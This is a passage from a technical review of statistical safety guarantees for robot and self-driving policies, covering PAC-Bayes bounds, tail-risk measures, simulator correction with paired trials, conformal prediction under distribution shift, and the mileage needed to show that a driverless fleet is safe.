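The most detailed results are for a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays and turns away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies differ in how strongly they react to obstacles in each direction. The table compares the published bounds with the true collision rate, estimated on 100,000 further courses. The last column gives the bound the designer could expect after training on half the courses and verifying on the other half. This assumes the policy would be equally good and would collide in 4 of 50, 44 of 500 or 415 of 5,000 verification courses.

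| Courses | PAC-Bayes bound | True collision rate | Bound from a verification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.093 |

All the bounds hold with 99% confidence. With 100 courses, PAC-Bayes is better than a verification set because it uses all the courses for both training and certification. The two approaches are about equal with 1,000 courses, and the verification set is slightly better with more. A verification set also works for a network with fixed weights.

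The difference can be larger for neural networks, where D tends to be higher. Majumdar and colleagues used 2,000 objects to train a network to grasp with a simulated robot arm. The PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%. The arm then grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, and this test alone supports a guarantee of about 79% at the same confidence. The PAC-Bayes term still helped in training, since a network trained without it grasped only 78.0% of the new objects.

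For the drone, Majumdar and colleagues used 100 candidate policies and 1,000 simulated courses, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone then flew at 2 m/s for five seconds in a netted area and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because 18 successes in 20 trials are compatible with any success rate between 68% and 99%. A motion-capture system located the obstacles, and a computer calculated what an onboard depth sensor would have measured, so the trials tested the simulated flight dynamics but not real sensing.

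The guarantee covers only new courses from the simulator. It would extend to the netted area if the real courses came from the same distribution and the simulator predicted every crash correctly, but computing the PAC-Bayes bound does not test either condition.

### Guarantees for a single policy

The bound limits an average over policies as well as over courses. If a manufacturer draws one policy for each drone and never changes it, an average failure rate of 11.4% could mean that 11.4% of the drones crash on every course, like the robots with policy B in the first section. Each drone could instead draw a new policy before each flight, but many operators would not want a safety-critical machine to change its behaviour at random.

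Some newer bounds apply to a single policy drawn from the trained distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that replaces D with the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how likely the policy is under the trained distribution and under the prior. The bound's permitted probability of failure then covers unlucky draws of the policy as well as of the data.

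Other work adapts the bound to different kinds of control. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses network architectures that keep the controlled system stable whichever policy the designer draws. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that allows for dependence between successive steps of a run, which ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds do not. The bound depends on the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the system.

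A penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound can improve training without giving a usable guarantee. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty to train diffusion policies, which produce a movement by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. On the hardest of the simulated tasks, hanging up a tool, the success rate rose from 40% to 74%. On two others it fell, from 92% to 90% and from 76% to 70%. The bound is on the error in predicting the noise, so even a valid bound would not limit the failure rate. The method also multiplies D by a factor between one millionth and one ten-thousandth, and the deployed robot uses the average weights instead of random ones.

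The real robot arm in that study completed all 200 test movements. For each of four tasks, Yeganegi and colleagues generated only five trajectories and replayed each one ten times without feedback. The repetitions mainly show that the arm can reproduce a trajectory reliably. With five successes in five trajectories, the failure rate for new trajectories on a task could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

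### From average cost to tail risk

The bounds so far limit the average cost. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) extends PAC-Bayes to the CVaR. The proof uses the weights from the CVaR's dual form to turn it into an ordinary average of weighted costs, then applies a PAC-Bayes argument to that average.

For costs between 0 and 1, let R̂ be the CVaR calculated from the training data. With confidence 1 − η, the average CVaR of the drawn policies is at most

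R̂ + √(5.4 R̂K/(αN)) + 2eR̂ + 5.4K/(αN)

Here K = D + ln(2m/η), where m is log₂(N/α) rounded up, and e = √(ln(2m/η)/(2αN)) + ln(2m/η)/(3αN). This bound differs from the earlier one mainly in using αN instead of N, because only a fraction α of the courses contributes to the tail.

With 1,000 courses, D = 10, α = 0.1 and 99% confidence, K is 17.9 and the last term alone is 0.97. The bound is therefore almost uninformative, even if the policy had zero cost in training. Reducing the last term to 0.05 takes about 20,000 courses.

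When failures are rare, a simpler bound works better. The CVaR of a nonnegative cost is at most its mean divided by α, because the weights in the CVaR never exceed 1/α. If a policy has no crashes on 1,000 training courses, its average cost is guaranteed to be at most 0.019, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 0.19. This bound is too loose when the average cost is not close to zero. Suppose the cost is a scaled flight time with a mean of 0.3 and a training CVaR of 0.5. Dividing the mean by 0.1 gives a bound of 3, which is useless for a cost that cannot exceed 1. The theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues gives a bound of 0.60 with 100,000 courses.

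Atbir and colleagues extend the theory to groups of data. They calculate the average loss in each group and let an adversary raise the weight of any group by a factor of up to 1/α. A robot designer could use terrain types as groups, so that good results on roads would not hide poor results on gravel. The designer must define the groups in advance, and each group needs enough examples.

### Training on the worst fraction of environments

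Reinforcement learning can also optimize for the tail directly. In each round, the training program samples environments, runs the current policy several times in each, and updates it using only the environments with the highest average costs. With α = 0.1 and 200 environments, the 20 worst determine the update. This is less extreme than training on the single worst environment, as Rickard and colleagues did for the valley drone, but it still discards 90% of the runs.

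Outcomes vary by chance between runs in the same environment, so the program can select the wrong environments. Suppose the policy fails in 10% of runs in every environment. After ten runs in each, the tenth of environments with the most failures would show a failure rate of about 28%. The program would then train on environments selected by chance, and a designer who reported the 28% as the tail risk would overstate it almost threefold. New runs in the selected environments remove this bias from the estimate.

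Robust meta-reinforcement learning applies the same idea to policies that adapt. In meta-reinforcement learning, a policy learns to use its first few runs in a new environment to improve later ones, much as the valley drone could hover first to detect the drift. The robust version minimises the cost after adaptation in the worst fraction of environments. The policy has to explore enough to recognise a hard environment, but exploration is most dangerous in those environments. If the objective counts only the cost after adaptation, the policy may therefore crash while adapting. Including the first runs in the cost penalises these crashes.

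Training on the worst fraction gives no guarantee on its own, so a separate verification set is still needed. The two-layer theorem for the valley drone applies if each environment contributes one bound on performance after adaptation.

### Generating difficult cases

Randomly sampled training runs may contain few of the situations where a policy is likely to fail. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a generative model to find more of these situations. They first train a policy for 100,000 episodes with a standard algorithm. Meanwhile, a variational autoencoder learns to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and to generate similar images from such lists.

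They then record 1,000 runs, label each one as safe or unsafe, and fit two linear boundaries in the compressed space. A strict boundary encloses states that appear clearly safe, and a lenient one encloses a larger region. The states between the boundaries are doubtful, so the program generates more like them and trains for another 100,000 episodes. If the simulator can start from any state, training can begin in the doubtful ones. Otherwise, the program starts from states that led to similar situations in earlier runs.

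The tests used two simulated systems, a four-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. The table shows the reported lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe run, at 99.9% confidence.

| Training | Walker | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Second phase, standard training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Second phase, adversarial curriculum | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
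| Second phase, generated cases | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

Training on the generated cases produced the lowest upper figures. It also gave the walker an average reward of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.81 for standard training and 0.96 for the adversarial curriculum.

However, the figures are not reliable as guarantees. The formula used to compute them is based on the theorem for discarded samples but leaves out the factor in front of the theorem's sum. With 33 adjustable parameters and 100 unsafe runs among 1,000, the printed formula gives 0.175, while the theorem gives about 0.295.

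The boundaries are also unnecessary for estimating the overall risk, because they do not affect whether a run is unsafe. The designer can estimate this risk by counting unsafe runs, provided the runs begin in the usual starting states rather than the difficult ones chosen for training. If 100 of 1,000 independent runs are unsafe, the probability of an unsafe run is between about 7% and 13%, and each bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to choose training cases than as a way to certify the result.

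### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

As with the drone, all the guarantees from simulated runs may fail to hold for the real robot, because it may behave differently. Real trials avoid this problem but take much more work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines many simulated trials with a small number of real ones.

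The designer samples n + N environments and simulates the policy in all of them. In n of them, chosen at random, the real robot also performs the task. The estimate of real performance is

average simulated score in all n + N environments + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n pairs

If the average simulated score is 0.80 and the real scores in the pairs average 0.10 lower than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.70. Subtracting this difference corrects the simulator's average error, however large it is. A confidence interval for scores between 0 and 1 then gives a guarantee that holds for a finite number of trials.

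Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot arm, with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They photographed each object and used software to turn the photograph into a 3D model for the simulator. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. Each object counted as one sample, and its score was the average over five starting positions.

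With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the 60 real results alone. Reaching the narrower width without a simulator would take roughly 80 real objects, so the method needed just over 25% fewer hardware trials. It needed over 20% fewer for the second policy, π₀, a large model that follows written instructions.

### When the simulator adds nothing

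The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts which environments are difficult. With many simulated trials, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the differences between real and simulated scores. If the two scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, so the simulator helps only if ρ is above 0.5. Its average error does not matter. A simulator that always scores 0.3 too high is very useful, but random errors can make a simulator useless even if its average score is correct.

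When the objects started in one of four positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for π₀. Much of this correlation arose because the fourth position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator could not predict which trials in the three easier positions would go badly, so it no longer gave any advantage.

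Multiplying a moderately good simulator's scores by a constant below 1 could make them more useful. The correction term removes the resulting bias, and the best constant reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value. At ρ = 0.59 that is 65%, compared with 82% for unscaled scores of equal variance. The constant has to come from separate data. Badithela and colleagues also tried an existing method that estimates it from the same pairs, but its intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulated trials.

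They improved the correlation without further real trials by using the same random seed for the real and simulated policy and by averaging each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions.

The guarantee also requires the extra simulated environments to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. In the experiments, the extra objects came from an online collection, filtered to resemble the real objects. If they were easier and scored 0.10 higher in simulation, the estimate with 700 extra and 60 paired objects would be 0.092 too high, which is more than half the width of the interval. Comparing the pairs would not reveal this error, because none of the extra objects has a real score.

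To measure tail risk, the designer can replace each score with 1 if it falls below a required level and 0 otherwise. The same method then gives an interval for the probability of a violation. But if violations are rare, a few dozen real trials may contain none, and the interval will remain wide no matter how many simulations the designer adds.

### Large vision-language-action policies

π₀ is a vision-language-action policy, a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The tests above treat such a policy as a black box, so they work regardless of its size. They can certify an average success rate or limit the share of failures for a defined distribution of objects, scenes and instructions. For a household robot, defining that distribution is hard, since its users may phrase the same request in thousands of ways.

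Proofs that cover every possible input are much further from practical use. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with simple activation functions. They mostly cannot handle the transformers and diffusion models that large robot policies rely on, although researchers have made first attempts. Many tools also need an accurate model of how the robot and its surroundings move. For a policy that uses cameras, that model would also have to describe every image the robot might see. The tools have worked mainly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

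Some checks don't require analysing the policy's neural network. A reachability check calculates where a proposed movement could take the robot and rejects the movement if that region touches an obstacle. This can prevent collisions whatever policy proposed the movement, as long as the obstacle map and the robot model are accurate, but it doesn't check whether the robot is picking up the right cup. Falsification searches for a starting state from which the policy fails. Finding one proves that the policy can fail, but if the search finds none, there may still be one it missed.

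Run-time monitors track the robot as it works and stop it when a failure seems likely. Manganaris and colleagues report using them successfully on real robots with one and two arms. Conformal prediction can add a statistical guarantee to such a monitor. Suppose the monitor predicts a run's robustness score, and the designer has both the predicted and true scores for 99 earlier runs. The designer sorts these runs by how far the prediction exceeded the true score, from smallest to largest, and takes the 95th value. If that value is 8 cm and the monitor predicts a score of 12 cm for a new run, the lower limit for the true score is 4 cm. Limits computed this way hold in at least 95% of new runs, averaged over the possible sets of earlier runs.

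*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, finds a trade-off between how easy a judgment is to obtain and how much it reveals about the task. Human judgments are closest to the intended task but take the most work. Written rules are easy to apply but need reliable information about the state of the world. In a simulator, a program can look up whether a cup is on a plate, while a real robot has to infer this from images. Learned judges can assess many tasks with little effort but may fail on situations unlike their training data. A policy's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain, but it describes the model more than the task.

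Video models that generate imagined runs add another source of error. Wan and colleagues point out that a generated video can show a success where the real robot would have failed.

These errors carry over into any guarantee that relies on an automatic judge. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs and the judge overlooks a fifth of the failures. The measured failure rate will approach 8%, and more runs will make the designer more confident in the wrong number. The correction for imperfect simulators also works here. The designer can ask people to judge a random sample of the runs, then add the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts to the measured rate. The resulting interval is valid for the failure rate as people judge it, but the number of human judgments limits how narrow it can be.

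## When deployment conditions differ from the tested ones

The guarantees from test runs described so far all assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. Traffic, weather and users change, so this assumption may fail soon after a robot is deployed. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner for a vehicle whose surroundings have changed in this way.

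The vehicle drives along a simulated two-lane corridor and has to manoeuvre around two oncoming vehicles, A in the same lane and B in the other. In the original conditions, A and B stay in their lanes, ending within 0.015 of their starting lateral positions of −0.5 and 0.5 respectively. Rahaman and colleagues then create ten shifted environments in which both vehicles drive slightly faster and drift sideways. A ends between −0.06 and −0.03 in the first environment, close to the centre line, and between 0.21 and 0.24 in the tenth. B mirrors these movements.

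The planner predicts where A and B will go and keeps its vehicle out of a region around each prediction. It sizes these regions with conformal prediction, the method used for the run-time monitor in the previous section.

### Conformal prediction and what it averages over

Split conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on calibration runs that the designer did not use for training. Suppose there are 99 calibration errors. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability at least 0.9, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. If that calibration error is 40 cm, the region within 40 cm of the predicted position contains the true position with probability at least 0.9.

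The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent runs from one distribution satisfy this. The argument holds even if the predictor is poor, but the regions will then be large.

Each run must contribute a single number, so Rahaman and colleagues take the largest error over all times, prediction distances and vehicles. They first divide each error by a typical value so that distant predictions do not dominate. Their 90% target therefore refers to whole runs.

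The probability of 0.9 is an average over calibration sets as well as fresh runs, but the designer has only one calibration set. With 99 errors, 46% of calibration sets give a region that covers fewer than 90% of fresh runs, and 6% give one that covers fewer than 85%. A designer who wants a PAC guarantee can use the 95th smallest error instead, which gives a region that covers at least 90% of fresh runs with more than 95% confidence. Using the largest error gives the formula (1 − ε)^N from the first section.

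The 0.9 is also an average over environments. Suppose one day in ten is foggy, each calibration run is on a different random day, and every error in fog is larger than any error on a clear day. The 90th smallest of 99 errors then covers almost all clear runs, but on average only about 12% of foggy ones. With more calibration data, this share would approach zero. To get the same coverage in fog, the designer has to calibrate for fog separately, which requires foggy data and a robot that can recognise fog.

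### The price of a bounded shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, such as "the error is at most 40 cm". If the distance between testing and deployment is at most τ, the probability of that event falls by at most τ. With τ = 0.05, 90% coverage falls to 85% at worst. To keep 90%, the designer calibrates for 95% and uses the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. With τ = 0.1, no finite region can guarantee 90%, because a tenth of the runs could have arbitrarily large errors.

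Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine this with a second kind of shift, in which every error may change by at most r. This is a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the furthest that any outcome has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a permitted share of misses ε, and apart from a small adjustment for the number of samples, the corrected radius is

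(quantile of the calibration errors at level 1 − ε + τ) + r

The two terms suit different kinds of change. A slightly displaced sensor may change every error by 2 cm, so r is small even if the total variation distance is close to 1. A new type of road user that appears in 2% of runs gives τ = 0.02, but the errors in those runs may be several metres.

### Calibrating on generated errors

Correcting for the whole shift from the original conditions might leave the vehicle no room to drive, so Rahaman and colleagues first reduce the shift. The vehicle watches A and B for a short time and measures their average sideways speed. A diffusion model, trained on five of the ten shifted environments, then generates prediction errors typical of that speed. The planner calibrates on these synthetic errors and adds r to cover the remaining difference between them and real errors.

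The comparison covers four planners. The first follows *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the results when the vehicle plans its whole route at the start.

| Calibration errors | Correction r | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| From the original conditions | none | frequent violations |
| Generated for the measured speed | none | some violations |
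| Generated for the measured speed | estimated from runs in the new environment | near-perfect |
| Generated for the measured speed | calculated from the generator's error | near-perfect |

With both corrected planners, the regions also contained the true positions in about 90% of runs or more, as intended. When the vehicle replanned at every step, the uncorrected planners had fewer violations, even where their coverage was poor. Collisions happened only when another vehicle was far outside its region, so safety can be much higher than coverage.

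Rahaman and colleagues plot the safety rates without giving numbers and do not report how often the vehicle reached its goal, so readers cannot tell how much the larger regions reduce its progress. The guarantee also depends on the planner finding a permitted plan at every step, which becomes harder as the regions grow.

The test of new conditions was fairly mild, because four of the five environments the generator had not seen lie between two that it had. The measured speed is also an absolute value, so it is the same whether A and B drift together or apart. If the vehicle met traffic that drifted apart, it would calibrate on errors from traffic that drifts together, and nothing would indicate the mismatch.

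Generating 500 to 1,000 errors raises the computing time per step from 42 milliseconds to just under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough, but each step of the simulated vehicle lasts only an eighth of a second. Since the calibration covers the whole run, the vehicle could generate the errors once, right after measuring the sideways speed.

### Where the size of the shift comes from

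Data from the old conditions cannot show how far the new ones differ. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge this and propose two ways to find r when some data from the new environment are available.

One way to estimate the shift is to measure the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the generated errors and errors from real runs in the new environment. A designer with 99 such runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need to correct for shift. With only a few runs, the estimate is unreliable because this distance depends on the most extreme difference. For an environment with no data, data are pooled from the most similar known environments, which assumes that similar conditions lead to similar errors.

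The other way is to calculate r from a theorem about diffusion models. The theorem bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square distance, but the planner uses that bound in the correction for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which can be much larger. Suppose every error is 10 cm in calibration, but in deployment a quarter are 20 cm and the rest are still 10 cm. The 2-Wasserstein distance is √(0.25 × 10²) = 5 cm. Adding it to the 10 cm calibration error gives a radius of 15 cm, which covers only 75% of runs.

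A valid correction exists but is larger. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is r, at most a fraction r²/Δ² of the errors can grow by more than Δ. To keep 90% coverage, the designer could calibrate for 95% and add 4.5r to the resulting error bound, which leaves 5% for errors that grow by more than 4.5r. The theorem also covers each prediction error separately, while the planner needs the largest error in a run, which depends on how the errors vary together. The simulated runs still reached the target, so the calculated r may have been larger than necessary, but the proof does not guarantee this.

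Aolaritei and colleagues had the same difficulty with photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Values of r and τ that just reached 90% coverage left about 7 of 182 possible classes for each photograph. They found these values by checking results against labelled photographs from the new locations, and they leave estimating them automatically to future work.

A designer without such data can instead report how large a shift the guarantee tolerates. Suppose the road has room for a region of 60 cm, and 97 of the 99 calibration errors are smaller than that. The 90% guarantee then holds for any total variation distance up to 0.07. The designer must still judge whether the real shift at the new site is within that limit.

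### Monitoring a run under shift

Shift also affects run-time monitors. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors for tasks written in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on the system's state with time-limited operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Every formula has a robustness score.

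In the main example, a simulated F-16 must stay at or above 60 feet at every time step from 0 to 105. The score is the lowest altitude minus 60 feet. At step 100, a neural network predicts the last five altitudes. The monitor calculates the predicted score from them, then subtracts a conformal margin for the prediction error.

Zhao and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 2,000 flights whose altitude had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet. They tested it on flights with a standard deviation of 3.5 feet, with a target coverage of 80%. They estimated that the total variation distance between the two distributions of prediction errors was at most 0.142. The corrected monitor therefore uses the 1,885th smallest calibration error as its margin, while ordinary conformal prediction would use the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions of the test, only the corrected monitor reached the target coverage.

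The distance between the distributions of complete flights is much larger, about 0.74, because the noise differs at all 106 steps. With that figure the monitor would have no finite margin, since a shift of 0.2 uses up all the permitted misses. The smaller figure is sufficient because the margin depends only on the error in the predicted score, and the distribution of a quantity calculated from a flight can never shift more than the distribution of the flights themselves. But Zhao and colleagues needed flights from the new conditions to estimate the smaller figure, and the guarantee does not include the error in this estimate.

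A low predicted score does not show which part of the task is in danger, so a second version of the monitor calculates a limit for every condition at every future time step. This version is more cautious, and in the F-16 test it reached 80% even without a correction for shift. Zhao and colleagues also extend both versions to drone swarms, using a logic with spatial operators. A user can require, for example, that every drone always be within a given distance of another drone that is above a certain height.

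### Shifts that a tail-risk certificate already covers

A bound on the CVaR or EVaR protects against some shifts without any correction. Suppose tests show that the CVaR of the cost Z at α = 0.1 is at most b. Let P be the test distribution and Q a deployment distribution in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as under P. For any threshold s, Z is at most s + max(Z − s, 0), so

E_Q[Z] ≤ s + E_Q[max(Z − s, 0)] ≤ s + 10 E_P[max(Z − s, 0)]

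Minimizing the right-hand side over s gives the CVaR under P, so the average cost in deployment is at most b. For other risk levels, 1/α replaces the factor of ten.

The CVaR bound covers any site that uses only part of the tested conditions, as long as that part had a probability of at least 10% in the tests and its conditions keep their relative frequencies. For the three robots on the shared floor, 149 runs with a lowest score of 0.2 put the CVaR at or below −0.14 with 95% confidence, so the average score is at least 0.14 in any warehouse that meets both requirements.

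This protection covers only the average. To limit the CVaR at α = 0.1 after a tenfold shift, the designer must limit it at α = 0.01 in the tests, because the two factors multiply. For the three robots, the worst-run bound would then need 1,497 runs instead of 149 to keep the weight on the assumed maximum cost at one fifth.

The EVaR covers every Q whose relative entropy D with respect to P is at most ln(1/α), which is about 2.3 at α = 0.1. Because the logarithm is concave, any z > 0 satisfies

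ln E_P[exp(zZ)] ≥ z E_Q[Z] − D

Rearranging this and replacing D with its limit gives

E_Q[Z] ≤ (1/z) ln( E_P[exp(zZ)] / α )

The lowest value of the right-hand side over all z is the EVaR.

Relative entropy averages the log-likelihood ratio over outcomes, so a single outcome can become far more than ten times as likely. If an accident has a 0.1% probability in testing, then at α = 0.1, CVaR covers an increase to 1% and EVaR covers an increase to about 43%.

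Relative entropy also adds up over independent steps. In the F-16 example, the extra noise contributes 0.0264 per step, or 2.80 over the whole flight. For any cost, a bound on its EVaR at α = 0.06 would therefore also bound its average on the noisier flights. No CVaR level gives this guarantee for every cost, because the wider noise makes extreme values arbitrarily many times more likely.

Neither CVaR nor EVaR covers conditions that were absent from the tests, just as the planner's model in the first section did not cover the road closure. Suppose a delivery robot takes exactly 20 minutes on every dry day and is tested only on dry days. Its CVaR and EVaR are 20 minutes at every α. If it rains on a tenth of the days in deployment and the robot takes 90 minutes in rain, its average time is 27 minutes.

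To include rain, the designer has to assume how often it occurs and how high the cost of a rainy run could be. If new conditions make up at most a share τ of runs and the cost of those runs never exceeds ℓ, where ℓ ≥ b, the average cost is at most (1 − τ)b + τℓ. A limit on the total variation distance allows for new conditions but doesn't bound their cost.

### Adjusting the region during operation

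A robot that observes its own prediction errors can correct its prediction regions while operating. Researchers call this adaptive conformal prediction, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023) applies it to robot motion planning.

In a simple version, the robot enlarges the radius by 9 cm after every miss and reduces it by 1 cm after every prediction that holds. After T predictions, the radius has changed by 10 × (number of misses) − T centimetres, so the share of misses is 0.1 plus the change in radius divided by 10T. If no error exceeds 2 m and the radius starts between 0 and 2 m, its net change never exceeds 210 cm in either direction. After 1,000 predictions, the share of misses is therefore between 7.9% and 12.1%.

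This holds for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary, so it requires no assumption about the shift. But it guarantees nothing about any particular moment. If the radius has shrunk to zero and a pedestrian suddenly causes errors of 2 m, the robot will miss 23 times in a row, which is almost three seconds at eight predictions per second. A robot could also reach the target rate without predicting anything, by using an enormous region nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

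The long-run average is useful when each miss does little harm, such as causing unnecessary braking. It is much less useful for collisions, because later accurate predictions cannot make up for hitting someone. An adversary could concentrate all the misses in moments when the robot is close to a person. If the region is fixed, the adversary can even leave it every time.

### People who react to the robot

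Pedestrians respond to what a car does, though not as adversaries. The calibration errors determine the radius, which determines the car's plan. The plan changes how pedestrians move, which changes the errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulates this with one car and one pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. The predictor ignores this reaction.

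The target coverage was 90%, but a predicted region with a radius of about 0.54 m, calibrated on pedestrians who did not react, covered almost none of the runs with the car present. Recalibrating after each change of plan while ignoring the effect of the next change also gave almost no coverage at first, but coverage recovered once the plan settled. These misses were not necessarily dangerous, since a pedestrian who steps away from the car leaves the predicted region but is safer.

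Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by assuming a limit on the reaction. The car starts with a radius that is known to be safe and changes its plan in stages. At each stage it measures the errors under the current plan. The next radius must cover the measured errors plus the largest change in the pedestrian's path that the new plan could cause. Let q be the radius that the measured errors require, and suppose that changing the radius by 1 m changes the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres. When q is below the current radius r, the next radius is

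(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. κ was 0.6 and the starting radius was 8 m. The measured errors required a radius of only 1.31 m, but the rule let the radius shrink only to 3.82 m in the first stage. After several more stages, it was about 1 m. For the car, the method kept its coverage at the target and settled at a radius of about 0.78 m. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to controllers that use barrier functions.

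All the methods in the drone test, including the uncorrected ones, were safe in every run, so the test does not show that the correction prevents collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour. The radius did settle in this test, but the proof that it converges does not apply because it requires κ to be below 1/3. The safety guarantee needs only κ below 1. Its 95% confidence applies to each stage separately, and over 20 stages the 5% error allowed at each stage adds up to 100%. To be confident in all the stages together, the designer has to divide the allowed error among them.

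The limit on the reaction is hard to justify for real people. A pedestrian might cross in front of a car approaching at 20 km/h but wait for one approaching at 21 km/h. A tiny change in the car's plan then changes the pedestrian's path by several metres, so no useful value of κ exists.

Training can create a similar loop without pedestrians. Wan and colleagues note that a conformal guarantee for an automatic judge of robot behaviour no longer holds once designers train a policy to satisfy that judge, because the trained policy's runs differ from the calibration runs. The designers can then collect runs from the finished policy and recalibrate the judge. With pedestrians, the robot has to make its first runs under each new plan before anyone has measured how people respond to it.

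## Self-driving cars: how rare a failure testing can rule out

Self-driving cars operate among people who react to them and in conditions that keep changing, and their worst failures are extremely rare. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 420 years to cover the average distance between two deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower.

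### From 275 million miles to 215 billion

Let H be the human death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The sample-size formula from the first section, with miles in place of runs, gives the distance n that a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below H:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − H) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are far more common than deaths among human drivers.

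A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its death rate is 20% lower, it can expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and it has only a 9% chance of having none. Each death raises the mileage required for the same conclusion:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
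| 10 | 1.56 billion |

(These figures assume that the developer fixes the mileage in advance.)

To find the mileage that would give a safer fleet a good chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock assume a true death rate λ below H. Over n miles, the fleet expects λn deaths, with a standard deviation of about √(λn). The expected count must fall short of the human figure, Hn, by 1.645 standard deviations for 95% confidence and by another 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing. Setting (H − λ)n equal to 2.487√(λn) and solving for n gives

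n = λ (2.487 / (H − λ))²

Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars, and demonstrating a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. If a 50% chance of passing is acceptable, the test for a 20% improvement takes 5 billion miles.

These figures are reliable for small improvements, where the test would include dozens of deaths, but not for large ones. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the minimum for a fleet with no deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND report and similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo for using this normal approximation with small numbers of crashes. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution gives 578 million miles. Over that distance, the fleet has an 87% chance of having no more than the two deaths in the table. The often-quoted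 billions of miles therefore apply to a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers.

These calculations treat H as a known constant, but it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If ordinary cars became safer still, automated cars would have to meet a stricter standard.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest public record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

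| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
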